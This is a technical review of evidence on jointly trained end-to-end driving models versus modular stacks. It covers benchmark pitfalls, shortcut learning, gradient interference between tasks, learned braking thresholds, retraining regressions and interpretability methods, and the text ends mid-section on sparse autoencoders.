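UniAD was not trained fully jointly either. Hu and colleagues trained perception first and then the whole model. However, a diagram in the slides for the accompanying talk, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, marks the encoder that turns camera images into a top-view grid of features as frozen during the second stage. Training on planning errors could therefore change how the model tracked and forecast objects, but not how it converted images into that grid.

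The full version of UniAD also uses a hand-written step. After the network outputs a trajectory, an optimiser shifts it away from areas predicted to be occupied. In a separate test of the planner, this step lowered the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent. Some of UniAD's advantage may therefore come from this step, which Hu and colleagues added after training.

### Boxes against learned features

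In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) tested UniAD's components more systematically. They first found that the usual scoring was unreliable. By the UniAD team's method, even the human drivers' recorded trajectories "collided" in 0.38 per cent of cases, because the scoring ignored which way the car was facing and used a coarse grid. It also left out pedestrians. After these faults were corrected, UniAD's collision rate was 0.40 per cent, and it fell to 0.16 per cent when the hand-written optimiser was removed. The UniAD team had found that the optimiser helped. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this disagreement, and these differences also make collision rates from different papers on nuScenes hard to compare.

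Weng and colleagues' most relevant experiment tested the connection between perception and planning. UniAD's planner normally takes the top-view grid as a direct input, so it can bypass the other parts. They removed that input and gave the planner information from one part at a time, either as a finished output or as learned features.

| What the planner receives besides the route command | Average distance from the human's path (m) | Average collision rate (%) |
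|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.66 | 5.88 |
| Object boxes | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Learned features of the objects | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Finished map | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Learned features of the map | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Top-view grid and object features | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The collision rate was about seven times as high with boxes as with learned features from the same part. This is the best published evidence for Elluswamy's claim that the interface is lossy. But it exaggerates the loss in a real modular stack, where the planner would get boxes, predicted paths and a lane map together. The planner in the "boxes" row had no map, whereas the learned object features could include road information because the part that produced them had access to the top-view grid.

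More connections between modules did not always help. Removing a link that fed noisy lane features to the motion forecaster lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.40 to 0.30 per cent. In an improved version that had neither that link nor the optimiser, adding a finished map to the forecaster's input raised the rate from 0.13 to 0.63 per cent. Information passed between parts of a jointly trained model can still make the driving worse, even though the parts could in principle learn to ignore it.

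Weng and colleagues also tested a planner that reads only the top-view grid, with the other parts used only as training tasks. Removing the motion-forecasting task raised the collision rate from 0.20 to 0.60 per cent. Removing the mapping task did not raise collisions, but it increased the share of planned positions outside the correct lane from 1.2 to 3.0 per cent. The labels that people had added to the recordings were therefore an important source of the planner's skill. All these results come from open-loop tests, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge.

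### Why open-loop scores misled

In 2023 AD-MLP, a very simple network, matched the leading models on nuScenes without a camera, using only the car's recent path, its speed and similar measurements. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a still simpler version that did not receive the past path. It averaged 0.35 metres from the human driver's path and had a collision rate of 0.37 per cent. UniAD, which used cameras and had the same speed data in its planner, averaged 0.46 metres with the same collision rate.

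One reason is that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Another is that an open-loop test gives the model the human driver's speed and acceleration. If the driver has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the model can continue the deceleration without detecting the pedestrian. The next image also always comes from the human's drive, so a small steering error never leads the model into an unfamiliar situation.

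Li and colleagues then tested which inputs a leading model called VAD used. When they replaced all its camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely, but its planned trajectories hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, the trajectories became wildly unrealistic. VAD had no hard labels to discard the images' content before it reached the planner, but the planner had learned a shortcut that ignored most of that content. This matters for the removal argument, under which information stays available until the last decision, because the image content was available in VAD and still made little difference to the planned trajectories.

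The problem appeared even in open-loop tests when the scenes were harder. On 686 frames in which the car turned or changed lanes, Weng and colleagues measured a collision rate of 0.94 per cent for their reimplementation of AD-MLP and 0.15 per cent for UniAD, although AD-MLP had done better on the full set. Elluswamy described the same problem at Tesla, where a model can look excellent in open-loop tests and still drive badly.

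### Closed-loop results on Bench2Drive

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next. Bench2Drive, a widely used example, has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of routes that a model completes in time without breaking a traffic rule. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

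The first five rows below come from *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the model VeteranAD. The last row comes from *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

| Model | Open-loop error (m) | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 3.64 | 18.05 | 0 |
| UniAD, larger version | 0.73 | 45.81 | 16.36 |
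| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 59.90 | 30.00 |
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 | 63.46 | 35.01 |
| VeteranAD | 0.60 | 64.22 | 33.85 |
| ADT | – | 77.90 | 55.00 |

AD-MLP completed no routes successfully. The table also shows that open-loop error is a poor predictor of driving performance. TCP-traj strayed more than twice as far from the reference path as UniAD but succeeded on nearly twice as many routes.

Jointly trained models have improved a lot on this test. UniAD succeeded on 36 of the 220 routes, and in June 2026 ADT, the best model in that comparison, succeeded on 121. On the other 99, ADT ran out of time, broke a rule or crashed. These are research models, and many have far less training data than a commercial system, so their failures don't show how Tesla's or Wayve's cars drive.

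Bench2Drive also has a comfort score, but it is a poor test of Elluswamy's claim of smoother driving. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that it mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. With their corrected version, the correlation was 0.06.

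### NAVSIM and the rule-based planner

NAVSIM, another benchmark, allows a comparison with a planner that follows hand-written rules. It uses real recordings, chosen to leave out trivial driving. The model proposes a trajectory, and a simulator moves the car along it. As *MOJITO* (2026) explains, other road users do not react to what the car does. NAVSIM is therefore stricter than the old open-loop tests but is not a full closed-loop test.

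The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scores 89.1 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues report lower scores for UniAD (83.4) and PARA-Drive (84.0), and a higher score for their own VeteranAD (90.2). *CLOVER* (2026) also reports a higher score, 94.5, for a model that proposes many trajectories and ranks them.

The comparison is uneven in both directions. PDM-Closed receives the true positions of road users and lanes from the dataset, so it is never affected by a missed pedestrian or an object label that flips between classes. A real modular stack with the same planner would probably do worse. But PDM-Closed dates from 2023, and a system that beats it may not beat the best rule-based or hybrid planner that a company could build today.

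The score's components are more informative than the total. In the breakdown in *TerraTransfer++* (2026), PDM-Closed gets 94.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 99.9 for progress along the route. VeteranAD gets 99.1 and 83.1. VeteranAD avoided more collisions while working from camera images, but it also made less progress, and a more cautious car has fewer chances to hit something. PDM-Closed also has an advantage on the progress score, because NAVSIM measures progress against an upper limit that PDM-Closed itself estimates, as *MomADv2* (2026) describes.

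A harder version called navhard adds a second stage, in which the model plans again from synthetic views, as if the car had ended up in a slightly different place, to test whether it can recover from small deviations. *CLOVER* reports 90.4 on the ordinary scenes of the second NAVSIM edition but only 48.3 on navhard, which equalled the strongest published result in May 2026. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because navhard multiplies the scores of its two stages, so two stages at 70 per cent each would give 49. But the model still does much worse when the scenes are difficult and the view no longer matches the recording.

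### Gains from joint training and gains from other sources

To isolate the effect of joint training, researchers would have to train the same parts on the same data, once separately and once together, and compare how the two versions drive. None of the experiments above does this. Two results from 2026 come closer, and neither supports sending every error back through the whole model.

*Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a model in which a learned control part follows the planner. A setting, λ, determines how much of the control part's error flows back to correct the planner, from none at λ = 0 to all at λ = 1. Tesla's approach, as Elluswamy describes it, lets these corrections flow from the controls all the way back to the sensor input. In the closed-loop test, blocking the correction changed the driving score by no more than random variation would. Letting all of it through made the score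 significantly worse and increased the planner's average route error from 0.165 to 0.207 metres. The experiment tested only the last connection, between the planner and the control part, and the planner still had its own training target, so the results don't show whether planning errors usefully correct perception.

*Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) addresses that earlier join. Its method assigns the perception and planning targets to separate sets of weights so that they interfere less with each other. This improved the Bench2Drive results of HiP-AD, a jointly trained driving model, in both open and closed loop. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that letting errors flow through the whole model is not enough to make perception serve planning.

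A developer can also use learned features without full joint training, by training perception first, freezing it, and then training a planner on its features. UniAD's image encoder was frozen in this way. A stack may therefore get the large advantage that features had over boxes in the PARA-Drive experiment even if planning errors are never used to train its perception.

Causes other than joint training account for part of the progress. The larger version of UniAD succeeded on 16.4 per cent of Bench2Drive routes and the smaller one on 13.2 per cent. TCP-traj learned from an expert driving model's internal features as well as from its driving, and Chen and colleagues credit imitation of such experts with a significant improvement in closed-loop driving. Sensors seem to matter less on NAVSIM, where Transfuser scored 84.0 with cameras and lidar and its camera-only variant scored 83.8. For rare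 events, data may matter most. Elluswamy attributed the early braking behind the spinning car to an end-to-end system "with a ton of data". Only Tesla could test how much of that skill would remain if it trained the same model on less data.

Joint training lets developers leave out particular messages and rules, an advantage that needs no benchmark to establish. For example, a model that never ties an object's history to its label cannot lose the history when the label changes. There is also good evidence that richer messages help, although it comes from open-loop tests. The evidence that training the earlier parts on planning errors makes them safer is weak. Because all these benchmarks average over many scenes, they don't show whether a jointly trained model brakes in time for a person whose label keeps changing.

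## What interactions can form inside a jointly trained model?

Critics of joint training argue that a model with no fixed messages between its parts can still lose or misuse information needed for braking. Researchers have demonstrated some of these failures in current driving models, while the arguments for others rely on toy examples or on analogies with language models.

### Copying the car's own past

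Most jointly trained models first learn by imitation, which favours any input that helps predict the driver's next action, even if that input was not the driver's reason for acting. The car's own motion is one such input. The open-loop tests showed that once the human driver has begun braking, a model can continue to brake without detecting the pedestrian. When the model drives, no human begins the braking, so the model lacks that cue.

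De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, called this error "causal misidentification". They found it in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings, and showed that access to more information can make an imitating model perform worse. This is a problem for the removal argument, which relies on giving the planner more information. However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that De Haan and colleagues deliberately added the misleading cue to simplified environments. It describes a more common form, the copycat problem, in which the cue is the previous action. In 2019, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described an "inertia problem" in simulated driving. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary, so a model that has stopped may fail to move off again.

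The problem persists in newer models. As the previous section described, VAD's planned trajectories hardly changed when its camera images were blank. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave VAD a false speed of zero. Its average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, and its success rate in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive fell from 16.9 to 3.5 per cent. They then built a model that withholds the car's speed from the scene encoder and adds it later. With the same false input, its error still rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres and its success rate fell from 19.2 to 5.8 per cent.

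This test is weaker evidence than it appears, because any planner needs the car's speed, and a hand-written one would also go wrong if given a false value. Stronger evidence requires a test that changes only the hazard.

### A stopped car that the model detects and hits

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which combines camera images and text with driving. Alpamayo writes a short explanation of the scene and then generates a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

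The researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane. A simple classifier that read the model's internal visual features could distinguish them almost perfectly, yet 58.1 per cent of the planned trajectories ran into the obstacle. Adding a correction that pushed the trajectory to stop short of the obstacle's exact position reduced this to 14.5 per cent, so about three quarters of the original collisions were avoidable. The remaining collisions were all at the shortest distance, 8 metres, which was too close for the car to stop.

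The study also included closed-loop tests in reconstructions of real drives. In one test, a car ahead stopped at a place it had driven through in the recording. The model had to brake to avoid it in 24 scenes. It was about 2 metres per second slower than in a run where the other car kept moving, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. With the correction and the exact position, it hit none.

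The model's features thus contained information about the hazard, and the trajectory generator could produce a safe stop, but the features did not influence the trajectory as they should have. On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's motion history changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The written explanation had even less effect. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

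This result comes closest to an interface hazard of all those on jointly trained models, because both parts could do their work but the combination was dangerous. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge most of its limits. All the hazards were synthetic. A classifier's success shows that the features contained the information, but not that the planner used it or could easily have used it. The evidence from real roads is also weaker than it first appears. In 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance varied with the car's speed and not with the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, but most of these obstacles were cars parked at the kerb, for which a good driver wouldn't brake either.

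Tests of two other models were less controlled. Senna outputs a decision in words, and that decision was to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of cases both with and without a hazard. VaVAM receives video but no explicit speed, which should make copying harder. It steered around obstacles more often, but it collided at the same rate in closed loop and left the road in most runs. Removing the speed input is therefore not enough to make a model respond safely.

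Other work suggests that how much a model relies on each input varies with the task. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) found that models given both images and trajectory data bypass the images when reasoning about the car's motion. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded the images in several ways and found that the driving depended on them to different degrees in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

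### One sensor crowding out another

Sensors can compete in the same way. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, uses this point to argue against end-to-end designs. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, gives a mathematical example with three sensors, each independently wrong with a small probability ε. The lidar and the radar show the correct yes-or-no answer directly, but the camera shows it only through a combination of several inputs, which takes much longer to learn.

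If developers train a separate model for each sensor and take a majority vote, the system errs only when at least two sensors are wrong, which happens with probability about 3ε². For ε = 1/1,000, that is 3 in a million. A single network trained on all the sensors stays at an error of about ε, or 1 in 1,000, for 1/ε times as long as it takes to learn the camera on its own, which is 1,000 times as long in this example.

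The likely reason is that the lidar and radar already give the right answer in almost every training example. The camera is useful only when those two disagree, which happens in about 2 out of 1,000 examples, so training does little to make the network learn from it.

The slides give no proof of the theorem, and the example is simpler than any driving model. It also assumes independent errors, which favours Mobileye's design, because heavy rain or low sun can affect several sensors at once and make the majority vote wrong. Developers can avoid the problem by training the camera part first, as the UniAD team did with its perception part. The example shows that joint training can leave a useful sensor underused, but it is not evidence that this happens in any actual car.

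A related weakness appears when sensors fail after training. According to *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), existing models that combine cameras and lidar weight each sensor based on learned features, not its physical condition. A model could therefore keep relying on a camera with a dirty lens, although this is a gap in the design and not a measured crash.

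### Tasks that share weights

A jointly trained model often uses the same weights for several tasks. When training corrects the weights for task A, it also changes the result for task B. For a small step of size η, the change in B's loss is roughly

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses. If they point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and both tasks improve. If they point in opposite directions, it is negative and B gets worse.

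*Divide and Merge* (Shen, Taş and colleagues, 2025) measured this interference in UniAD and in SparseDrive, a similar model. It compared each model's tracking before and after the training stage that adds prediction and planning. It also tested versions that learn an object's motion separately from its appearance.

| Model | Tracking accuracy, before → after | Identity switches, before → after |
|---|---|---|
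| UniAD | 0.374 → 0.354 | 816 → 1,381 |
| UniAD, motion learned separately | 0.394 → 0.393 | 781 → 767 |
| SparseDrive | 0.395 → 0.376 | 602 → 559 |
| SparseDrive, motion learned separately | 0.396 → 0.395 | 608 → 571 |

Training for the driving task made tracking less accurate in both original models. The paper attributes this to each object having only 256 learned numbers, some of which now describe its future motion and are of little use for recognising it. The measurements are consistent with this, since fewer of UniAD's numbers contributed to classification after the second stage. But UniAD's lane maps improved in the same stage, so interference does not affect every task.

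Worse tracking would matter only if the planner needed tracking. Separating the two kinds of learning reduced UniAD's collision rate from 0.150 to 0.127 per cent and SparseDrive's from 0.097 to 0.093 per cent, so any harm to planning from learning them together was modest, at least in these open-loop tests.

Tang and colleagues describe a stranger conflict, between mapping and planning. Suppose training penalises a planned path that comes within 1 metre of the kerb. Let *p* be the sideways position of the path and *k* that of the kerb in the model's own map. Inside that margin, the penalty is

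L = 1 − (k − p)

Training can reduce *L* by moving the path away from the kerb or by moving the mapped kerb away from the path, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. The map has its own training target, which pulls the kerb back towards its true position, so the outcome is a compromise. In a modular stack, the planner cannot edit the map. Tang and colleagues added a training task to prevent this conflict, which reduced the path error from 0.52 to 0.47 metres but left the collision rate at 0.12 per cent. They did not show a model that had learned to misplace a kerb, so the mechanism is plausible but only indirectly supported.

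### Is there a learned track reset?

In models such as UniAD, a query carries the memory of one object from frame to frame. According to Shen and colleagues, the tracker keeps a query only if its confidence score is above a set threshold. If a pedestrian's score drops below the threshold, because a van hides her or because she looks unusual, the tracker can discard her query and assign her a new one when it detects her again. In Shen and colleagues' own design, the tracker also discards the separate motion memory, because that memory follows the object query.

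The threshold is a hand-written rule inside a jointly trained model. It resembles Uber's track reset, but its trigger depends on confidence rather than a change of label. Published tracking results include identity switches, in which a tracker replaces the identity of an object it is following, and UniAD made these switches 69 per cent more often after joint training. That such a switch has ever delayed braking is conjecture. A researcher could test for this effect by replacing the query of a person who is crossing the road, leaving the images unchanged, and comparing the planned speeds with and without the replacement.

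Some models, such as VAD, don't track objects and so have no track to reset. VAD instead takes their movement from the top-view grid, which combines information from several frames. Memory could still fade there, but there is little direct evidence on memory. UniAD's standard training uses sequences of five frames in the first stage and three in the second. Shen and colleagues found that the shorter sequences made perception worse, so they used three frames in both stages to keep this effect out of the comparison in the table. Their result doesn't show that a model on the road forgets a pedestrian who has walked behind a van.

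### A braking threshold that nobody wrote

Uber's action suppression held back braking for one second to avoid false alarms. A model can learn to do something similar from the costs used in its training. Let *P* be the probability that a hazard is real, C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Assume that braking always prevents the harm and that necessary braking costs nothing. The expected cost of braking is then (1 − P) × C_false, and the expected cost of driving on is P × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

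P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With a penalty of 1 for false braking and 100 for failing to brake for a pedestrian, the braking threshold, which is not written anywhere in the code, is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the developer weights false braking 20 times more heavily, perhaps because passengers complain about it, the threshold rises to 20/120, or about 17 per cent. A model that estimates a 10 per cent chance of a pedestrian stepping out would then drive on instead of braking.

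A higher threshold also delays braking. Suppose each new frame doubles the odds that the hazard is real. The odds needed for braking are C_false/C_miss, so they too rise by a factor of 20, and the model needs log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 more frames to reach them. At ten frames per second that takes 0.43 seconds, and a car at the speed of Uber's test vehicle travels almost 9 metres in that time. Unlike the delay from Uber's rule, this one shrinks when the evidence is strong. If a person is standing in full view in the lane, the model might pass both thresholds in a single frame.

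The choice of training clips can have the same effect as the costs. If 10 per cent of scenes of a certain kind contain a hazard, the odds are 1 to 9. If the training set contains 20 times too many harmless scenes of that kind, the model learns odds of 1 to 180, or about 0.6 per cent, and doesn't brake even with the lower threshold.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a case close to this one in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They inserted a parked vehicle into reconstructed street scenes and had a pedestrian walk out from behind it. Each scene had a matching version without the pedestrian. After five rounds of training on both versions, the share of scenes without a predicted collision rose from 39.0 to 76.5 per cent for a model called ReCogDrive, and the model seldom braked needlessly when there was no pedestrian. When the researchers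 left the pedestrian-free scenes out of the training, the share without a collision reached 94.4 per cent, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. They did not change any braking rule between these runs. They also did not measure a probability threshold, so the experiment supports the general idea but not the formula.

Luo and colleagues still chose a limit for false alarms, accepting a trained version only if it braked unnecessarily in at most 10 per cent of the twin scenes. An analyst looking for the counterpart of Uber's suppression rule might find it in a limit like this.

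The analogy breaks down for pure imitation, where training contains no cost for a crash. Suppose that drivers braked at 7 m/s² in 10 per cent of the scenes that look alike to the model and did not brake in the rest. What the model learns depends on how training measures error:

- With squared error, the best single answer is the average, a gentle 0.7 m/s² in every such scene.
- With absolute error, the best answer is the median, so the model does not brake until drivers braked in more than half of such scenes. That is a threshold of 50 per cent, however bad a collision would be.
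- A model that draws random samples from the range of human behaviour brakes in about one sample in ten.

The formula also treats braking as a yes-or-no choice, whereas a real model can slow a little while it gathers evidence. Even a model trained with explicit costs only approximates the lowest-cost action. The formula describes how training pushes a model's braking decisions, but engineers can't use it to calculate when a given car will brake.

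### Regressions after retraining

Because behaviours in a jointly trained model share weights, retraining the model to fix one behaviour can change another. When the new model gets a case wrong that the old one got right, researchers call it a negative flip, a term that *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses for image classifiers.

Luo and colleagues provide evidence from driving. They trained another model, AutoVLA, to stop before the line at stop signs, and its success rate rose from 10.0 to 89.7 per cent. When they started from a version already trained on emerging pedestrians, the rate reached only 59.9 per cent. The earlier training had made stopping at signs harder to learn, although the model largely kept its skill with pedestrians. To preserve what the model had already learned, they mixed ordinary driving data into every round of training and rejected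 any version whose error on the original driving task had risen by more than 10 per cent.

Changes in one stage of training can also make the next less effective. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, gave a model additional high-scoring trajectories to imitate. This raised its NAVSIM score after imitation to 87.2, but further training with rewards lowered it to 85.8. A model that had imitated only the recorded drives reached 90.3 after the same reward training. Their improved method solved 440 of 658 difficult scenes, 73 more than the standard one. The 73 is a net gain, so a developer who looked only at the totals would miss any scenes that the standard method solved and the new one did not.

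Fine-tuning for driving can also weaken more general abilities. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models with the general models they were built from. The driving versions scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. But across models these scores did not correlate with trajectory accuracy, so a lower score is not evidence of worse driving.

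In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Mobileye executives Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) argued that developers must be able to fix a repeatable mistake immediately without harming the rest of the system, and called end-to-end approaches "an engineering nightmare" in this respect. Their evidence was that GPT-4 had become worse at some things after updates. They offered no evidence from driving, but the newer driving experiments partly support them.

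Developers would like to know which cases to retest after changing a model. In language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the old model's low confidence does not fully explain which answers go wrong after an update, and that the best warning sign depends on the type of task. If driving models behave similarly, retesting only the scenes where the old model had low confidence would miss some regressions. Modular stacks also regress, because changing a rule can disrupt any part that uses its result, but an engineer can usually list those parts before making the change.

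### Glue code in the training data

"Glue code" is hand-written software that connects the parts of a system. Advocates of end-to-end driving see its absence as an advantage because it eliminates a source of bugs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) reply in *Autonomous decisions* that the glue code has moved from the car to the preparation of the training data.

The main example is the stop sign, which many human drivers roll slowly past. A model trained to imitate them would do the same, so someone has to remove the rolling stops from the recordings, as Elon Musk has said Tesla did. The software that removes them needs a definition of a full stop, perhaps a minimum time at zero speed within a certain distance of the line. This definition is a driving rule, although it never runs in the car. If it is wrong, training builds the error into the model's weights, and the error affects how the car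 drives.

In their slides, the two executives explain that imitation needs such filters because training makes the model's output resemble the most probable human action. The model is therefore more likely to produce what is "common & incorrect" than what is "rare & correct". Training with rewards can correct this, but somebody has to write the rewards.

Automatic labelling is another example. Many jointly trained models also learn to draw object boxes, and offline software produces some of the boxes they learn from. If that software makes an error, such as merging a pedestrian with the bicycle she is pushing, the model could learn to make the same mistake in every car that runs it.

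The argument is sound but limited. People still make the choices, and those choices can interact. For example, a filter that removes clips with abrupt braking, to make the ride smoother, might also remove many of the clips in which a driver reacted to a pedestrian. But the same argument applies to Mobileye. The company describes its own automatic labelling system, and its modular stack contains learned parts, so it has glue code both in the car and in its data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz add that bugs may be easier to find in a car's software than in data preparation, because there are established methods for finding software bugs. They phrase this cautiously and cite no measurements. It seems likely, though, because an engineer can run a faulty rule in the car's software and see what it does, but has to retrain the model to see the full effect of a faulty filter.

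### Can developers train the interactions away?

Supporters of joint training can reply that learned interactions are milder than hand-written ones. Uber's rule discarded an entire track when a label changed, whereas a small change in a learned feature usually changes the plan only a little. If the model weights something wrongly, more training can correct it, even if nobody has identified the cause.

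The first half of this reply is only partly reassuring. Alpamayo's response to the stopped car was graded, but Alpamayo still hit the car in more than half of the scenes that required braking. Sudden changes are also still possible. They can occur when a tracker drops queries that fall below a threshold, or when a model scores several trajectories and drives the best one, because a tiny change in the scores can turn a swerve into a stop.

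There is better evidence that researchers can reduce these interactions once they know about them, as they have with almost every one described here. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several remedies for causal confusion, such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) reports that adding reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, made a planner more adaptable than imitation alone. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), training can mitigate a shortcut in which the model simply heads for the next point on its route. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) shows examples in which, after five rounds of correction, a model no longer left the road or collided in situations where it previously had.

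But these repairs are usually partial. The redesign by Tang and colleagues still depended heavily on speed, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving. A repair can also differ from what its developers intended. In the experiment with emerging pedestrians, both VLA models learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, but their braking after the pedestrian appeared remained limited. In a test with a full-size vehicle, ReCogDrive passed safely in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 1 of 5 before the training. The training might help much less when a pedestrian appears where there is no parked vehicle to slow down for.

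Researchers also chose these hazards in advance and built scenes to expose them. Finding unknown hazards by waiting for them to occur on the road takes longer. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine 1,000 kinds of rare failure, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving, and a million cars that each drive for an hour a day. To make failures ten times rarer, the company would have to fix 900 of these kinds, which they estimate would take around three years even if every repair works and none causes a new failure.

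On their own assumptions it would take longer, because new kinds of failure appear less often as fewer remain undiscovered. Each kind occurs on average once in 1,000 days, so 90 per cent would have appeared after about 1,000 × ln 10 = 2,300 days, or more than six years. A fleet ten times as large would need less than eight months. The figures are invented, and as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede, nobody knows how many rare failures there are or how the probability is spread among them. Regressions would lengthen the process, since retraining could bring back failures the company had already fixed.

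## Can engineers find such hazards by looking inside the model?

Waiting for rare failures to happen on the road takes years, so it would help if engineers could find them in the trained network. Its developers can record every number it computes during a drive, change any of them and run the model again, but nothing labels what each number represents. An engineer watching the model's display can therefore miss a hazard that another tool could reveal.

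### What a correct box shows

Many jointly trained models draw boxes around road users as an intermediate output. A correct box shows that the model's features contain the pedestrian's position, but not that the planner used it. Often, one branch of the model computes the box from the features that represent the pedestrian, while the planner, a separate branch, computes the trajectory from those features and much other information. Training can make the first branch accurate while the planner hardly responds to those features. The screen can then show an accurate box around a pedestrian the car is not braking for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) points out that such outputs do not identify the features the planner used.

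A planner can also do well without labelled objects or maps. *GGDriver* (2026) describes planners that learn only from trajectories and their scores, and reports that on the NAVSIM benchmark they can match or exceed planners trained with such labels.

To find out whether the planner used the pedestrian's features, an engineer has to change them and see how the planned trajectory responds. Suppose she is crossing and the model plans to brake. The engineer deletes her features without changing the images, then runs the planner again. If the model no longer plans to brake, the planner was using those features. If it still does, it may be reacting to something else, such as the car's own deceleration, or it may be getting information about her from another source, such as the top-view grid in UniAD. The engineer also needs a control, because deleting any features can disturb a network. Deleting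 those of a parked car across the street should leave the plan almost unchanged.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar test on three models but altered the features instead of deleting them. The models receive lists of road users and a map, not camera images. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the 128 numbers that represent another vehicle, to predict which square of a grid that vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The classifier's weights also show the direction in which to change those numbers to move the forecast to a different square. In most scenes the researchers changed the forecast to put the other vehicle in the car's path, and in the rest they corrected a wrong forecast.

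The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained with rewards in a simulator, and 40 of 64 for a model that predicts the motion of several vehicles. This is good evidence that the forecasts influence the plan. In the other scenes, the planner may have ignored the new forecast, or the plan may have changed too little to detect. The researchers read the plan with a second classifier that uses the same grid of 12.5-metre squares, so a car that slows a little can stay in the same square. They did not check whether a car would have driven differently.

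In simulated collisions of the imitation model, the classifiers found a clear signal for the vehicle about to be hit only in the last second, which Jeon and colleagues consider too late to avoid the crash. But the result combines many collisions, so an engineer can't tell from it which situations cause the delay.

### Probes and attribution maps

A classifier of this kind is called a probe, and researchers can train one for anything they can label. To find out whether a model represents that a pedestrian is looking at her phone, they would collect clips of people who are and are not doing so, record the model's features for each clip, and train a probe to distinguish the two groups. Researchers must think of phones before they can test for them, so probes are better at testing for a suspected hazard than at finding an unknown one.

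A successful probe, like a correct bounding box, does not show that the planner used the information. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, detected stopped cars and still hit them. A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself from raw data that the model never combined. Jeon and colleagues guarded against this by training a second probe on the model's input and counting only how much the first probe improved on it.

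Attribution maps trace an output score, such as the rating of the chosen trajectory, back through the network and colour the pixels that contributed to it. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applies such maps to two planners, GTRS and iPAD, and lists several ways they mislead. A feature may describe the lighting or layout of the whole scene, which has no location to colour. It may respond to everything except a certain object, or depend on the car's speed and not on the image at all. In GTRS, the structure of the image-processing network also produced strong colouring in the middle of the picture that could hide the real signal.

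The same tracing gave a clearer result for iPAD. Motzkus and Bernhard found that the rear camera had no measurable influence on the model's prediction, and removing it did not change the internal features they examined. They suspect other models trained on NAVSIM data share this weakness. A hazard analyst could use this finding by testing lane changes in front of a fast vehicle approaching from behind. The finding is also more trustworthy than most coloured maps, because it is easier to show that an input has no effect than to explain what an effect means.

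### Sparse feature dictionaries

One number inside a network usually takes part in representing several unrelated things, so inspecting the numbers one at a time is of little use. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a dictionary *D* of directions and rewrites each list of internal numbers *x* as

x ≈ D z

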